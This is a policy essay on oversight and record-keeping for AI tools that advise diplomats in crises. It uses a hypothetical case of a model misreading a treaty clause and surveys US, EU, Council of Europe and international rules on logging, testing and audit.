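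| 21:14 | It listed four options and ranked a demand for withdrawal first, citing article 7 | All four options, in order |
| 21:40 | The officer read article 7, which requires only notice of troop movements, and wrote a warning | Her warning |
| 22:05 | The deputy director cut the briefing to one page and left out the warning | Both versions and his name |
| 22:30 | The minister approved the demand | Her name and her stated reason |

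Eight months later, a judge with a security clearance opens an inquiry. She can see from the log that the model misread the article, the desk officer caught the mistake and the deputy director removed the correction. Without the log, she would have to rely on two officials who remember events differently. The minister never saw the warning, but she also sent an ultimatum without asking to read the clause it relied on.

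The judge then asks technicians to put the same question to the same version of the model 50 times, and it misquotes article 7 in 40 of its answers. The fault is so regular that testing should have found it, and the vendor's e-mails show that another customer had reported a similar one in the spring. The technicians can run this test only if the ministry kept the old version or the contract required the vendor to keep it. Companies that supply models over the internet often withdraw old versions.

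The inquiry can now recommend that a reviewer's warning stay attached to any shortened briefing. It still can't establish whether Sudland's army would have opened fire anyway. The log also doesn't entitle the villagers' families to compensation, or even to read the judge's report.

### The American rules

From October 2024, the United States had rules that might have covered such a case. A framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 required extra checks for "high-impact" uses of AI in national security systems. These included uses where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security or international norms. Advice to issue an ultimatum could fit that description. The checks included realistic testing, operator training and steps against over-reliance. The framework also prohibited some uses, such as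 removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

President Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it together with "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. It applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or serves a national security role. Its addressees include the secretary of state, and federal law counts systems for classified foreign-policy information as national security systems. It would therefore cover an AI crisis adviser on the State Department's classified network. It probably does not cover StateChat, which handles unclassified material.

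The memorandum requires agencies to test their AI and make sure it is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency could reasonably conclude that it needs logs for this, but the memorandum does not mention logs or require a named decision-maker for each recommendation. The only task it gives the secretary of state by name is to prepare a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI.

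The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for specific obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. These obligations do not cover harm to foreigners from a badly advised ultimatum. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court, because its last section rules out any enforceable right against the government.

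The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for national security systems, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. No such policy appears to be public as of December 2026. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules may be classified.

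Critics and supporters have read the change differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, objects that the new text gives agencies little information on how to protect rights, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious, custodial stance from an administration that had previously left technology firms relatively unrestricted. Both readings can be right, since the government has taken more control over AI while accepting fewer detailed limits on its own use of it.

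Under the memorandum's rules for suppliers, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The law firm analysis on Mondaq also highlights the power to end contracts.

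The rule that a supplier can't modify a model without approval helps accountability, because the ministry knows when to repeat its tests and an inquiry knows which version gave the advice. But the rule also removes an outside check, since a company that discovered officials were using its model to draft nuclear threats could not switch it off without approval. Governments can fairly reply that voters never chose the company, but that reply would be stronger if a legislature or court could see what the government was doing with the model.

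A companion memorandum re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems to set minimum cybersecurity requirements, and the director of the National Security Agency can issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). These powers are better suited to an attack on the classified network than to a forged article collected with ordinary news.

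Separate rules govern tools outside national security systems. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, calls for testing, monitoring and human oversight when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each of these high-impact uses individually. A tool that decides who receives a benefit clearly fits this category. A tool that summarises cables for an official who then advises a minister would affect safety only indirectly, so a department could classify it as not high-impact even if the summary shaped an ultimatum.

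The State Department's own Foreign Affairs Manual makes the chief information officer accountable for the department's spending on information technology. Under another part of the manual, the department collects information even on AI uses that it may leave out of the public inventory, according to its *DOS Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024). That plan predates the current OMB memorandum, but if the practice continues, an inspector could ask for the internal list. The playbook also describes a privacy assessment and procedures for keeping records of AI-generated text. For agents, Ritualo promises "mission-specific guardrails" in addition to OMB's requirements.

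These are early steps toward a system of accountability, and most concern money, privacy and data security. No published rule requires the department to keep the full list of options a tool offered before an official shortened it.

### Europe and other ministries

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed AI law in force, largely does not cover this subject. Article 2 excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The article also leaves national security to the member states.

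The exclusion may not apply if a foreign ministry uses the same tool for both crises and trade talks. Even then, the Act's strictest duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that helps officials examine visa applications but not software that advises on negotiations, so an embassy's visa tool can face much closer legal scrutiny than a program that advises diplomats in a crisis.

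The Act does require companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A ministry that uses such a model benefits indirectly, but the companies' duties don't require it to log the model's advice or name the person who acted on it.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could therefore exempt an AI system that advises it in diplomatic crises, and no one outside would have the records needed to show that the government had broken the condition.

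Ministries can write their own rules without waiting for a treaty. The Philippine foreign ministry's academy consulted its employees and adopted guidelines under which AI complements human judgment and does not replace it, according to the ministry's *FSI Launches Policies and Guidelines on AI Use*. The principle is sound, but compliance is hard to audit because an official who copied the software's advice can claim to have used her own judgment.

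Rules also depend on staff knowing them. Robyn Scott, who runs Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, told the Indian conference about a survey of 5,000 public servants. According to Digital Watch's summary, over 90% saw great potential for AI in government, but only 26% said they understood their country's ethical framework for it.

### International commitments

International promises about human oversight of AI mostly concern weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers who decides but doesn't limit what software may recommend to that person, so a president who launched on a model's advice after a minute's thought would still comply with it.

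The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain in December 2024, affirming that international law applies throughout the life of such systems. In 2025 it adopted another on AI in nuclear command and control. Neither resolution binds states or deals with diplomats. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed the summit's declaration, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not endorse it.

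After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis if one side needed to explain that software had sent or distorted a message. That government would have to admit the fault to its rival during the crisis, and the rival would have to believe it.

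| Rule or commitment | What it covers | Does it reach advice to diplomats in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum of June 2026 | AI in national security systems and agencies | Yes, but only through general duties |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Other federal AI | Yes for unclassified tools, with strict checks only for high-impact uses |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | No |
| EU AI Act | AI on the European market | Mostly no |
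| Council of Europe convention | AI that affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties may exempt it |
| US-Chinese statement of 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution 79/239 and REAIM | Military AI | Not directly |

### Candour, leaks and delay

Many diplomats would object that a full log makes honest work impossible. Before offering Sudland 55% of the province's income, Norland's minister might ask the software what would happen if she offered 65%. That question would nearly reveal her walk-away value. A stolen log would be worth more to Sudland than a stolen cable, because it would also contain the concessions she considered and rejected.

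Records of the questions officials ask an advisory system could leak. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 State Department cables, and the American ambassador to Mexico resigned the next year after his frank reports angered the Mexican president. Officials who expect a similar leak will ask their awkward questions by telephone or type them into a chatbot on a private phone. Using the chatbot would be worse, because a company would hold the questions and the ministry would have no record of them.

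Encrypting the contents answers part of this objection. The software could encrypt each entry so that opening it takes two keys, one held in the ministry and one held by a judge or an auditor outside it. If the minister held both, she could keep the entries from an inquiry as well as from Sudland. Exploratory questions that led to no advice could be deleted sooner than those behind an actual decision. Two keys do not help much against a spy who reads the screen, though, and a ministry that can't secure its logs probably can't secure the tool either.

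Logs from these systems could be published on the same timetable as diplomatic cables, which diplomats already write candidly knowing that historians may read them in 30 years. Someone would have to review the logs before release, which would be a huge job if every question and draft were kept. The State Department's *State AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that machine assistance in declassifying old records reduced the volume for people to review by 80%, so similar tools might help here. However, that figure is the department's own, and a wrong decision about a recent log could expose a living source.

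Thirty years is also too long for the villagers' families to wait. A security-cleared judge or parliamentary committee could review the secret file within months and publish a short finding, for example that the ministry sent its demand based on a misquoted clause. The finding would not reveal any sources, but it would embarrass the government, which is a reason to let someone else decide when such a review begins.

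Most oversight measures take no time during a crisis, so the other complaint, that oversight is too slow, applies to only a few of them. Testing happens months before, the software writes the log automatically, and an audit comes afterwards. In the example, the only step that delayed the minister was the desk officer's reading of article 7, which took 26 minutes and was worth the delay.

When a crisis leaves too little time to check the system's advice, a government could let a minister act on it unchecked, provided the log marks it as unchecked and a review follows within a week. The State Department's manual similarly allows the review process for public statements to change for the duration of a crisis. The risk is that officials will declare an emergency whenever checking is inconvenient, and emergencies are when bad advice does the most harm. The exemption should therefore expire after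 a few days, and someone outside the minister's office should count how often she uses it.

Auditors don't have to read everything either. If 2% of a tool's recommendations contain an invented citation, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a tool invents citations in 2% of its recommendations, a random sample of 20 has about a 33% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance. A small team could review 100 recommendations in the quiet weeks after a crisis and would probably discover the problem. The team would probably miss a fault that appears once in 5,000 recommendations, and if that recommendation had led to an ultimatum, finding the fault afterwards would be too late. Someone should therefore read the clause an ultimatum relies on before it is sent, even if the minister has to wait half an hour.
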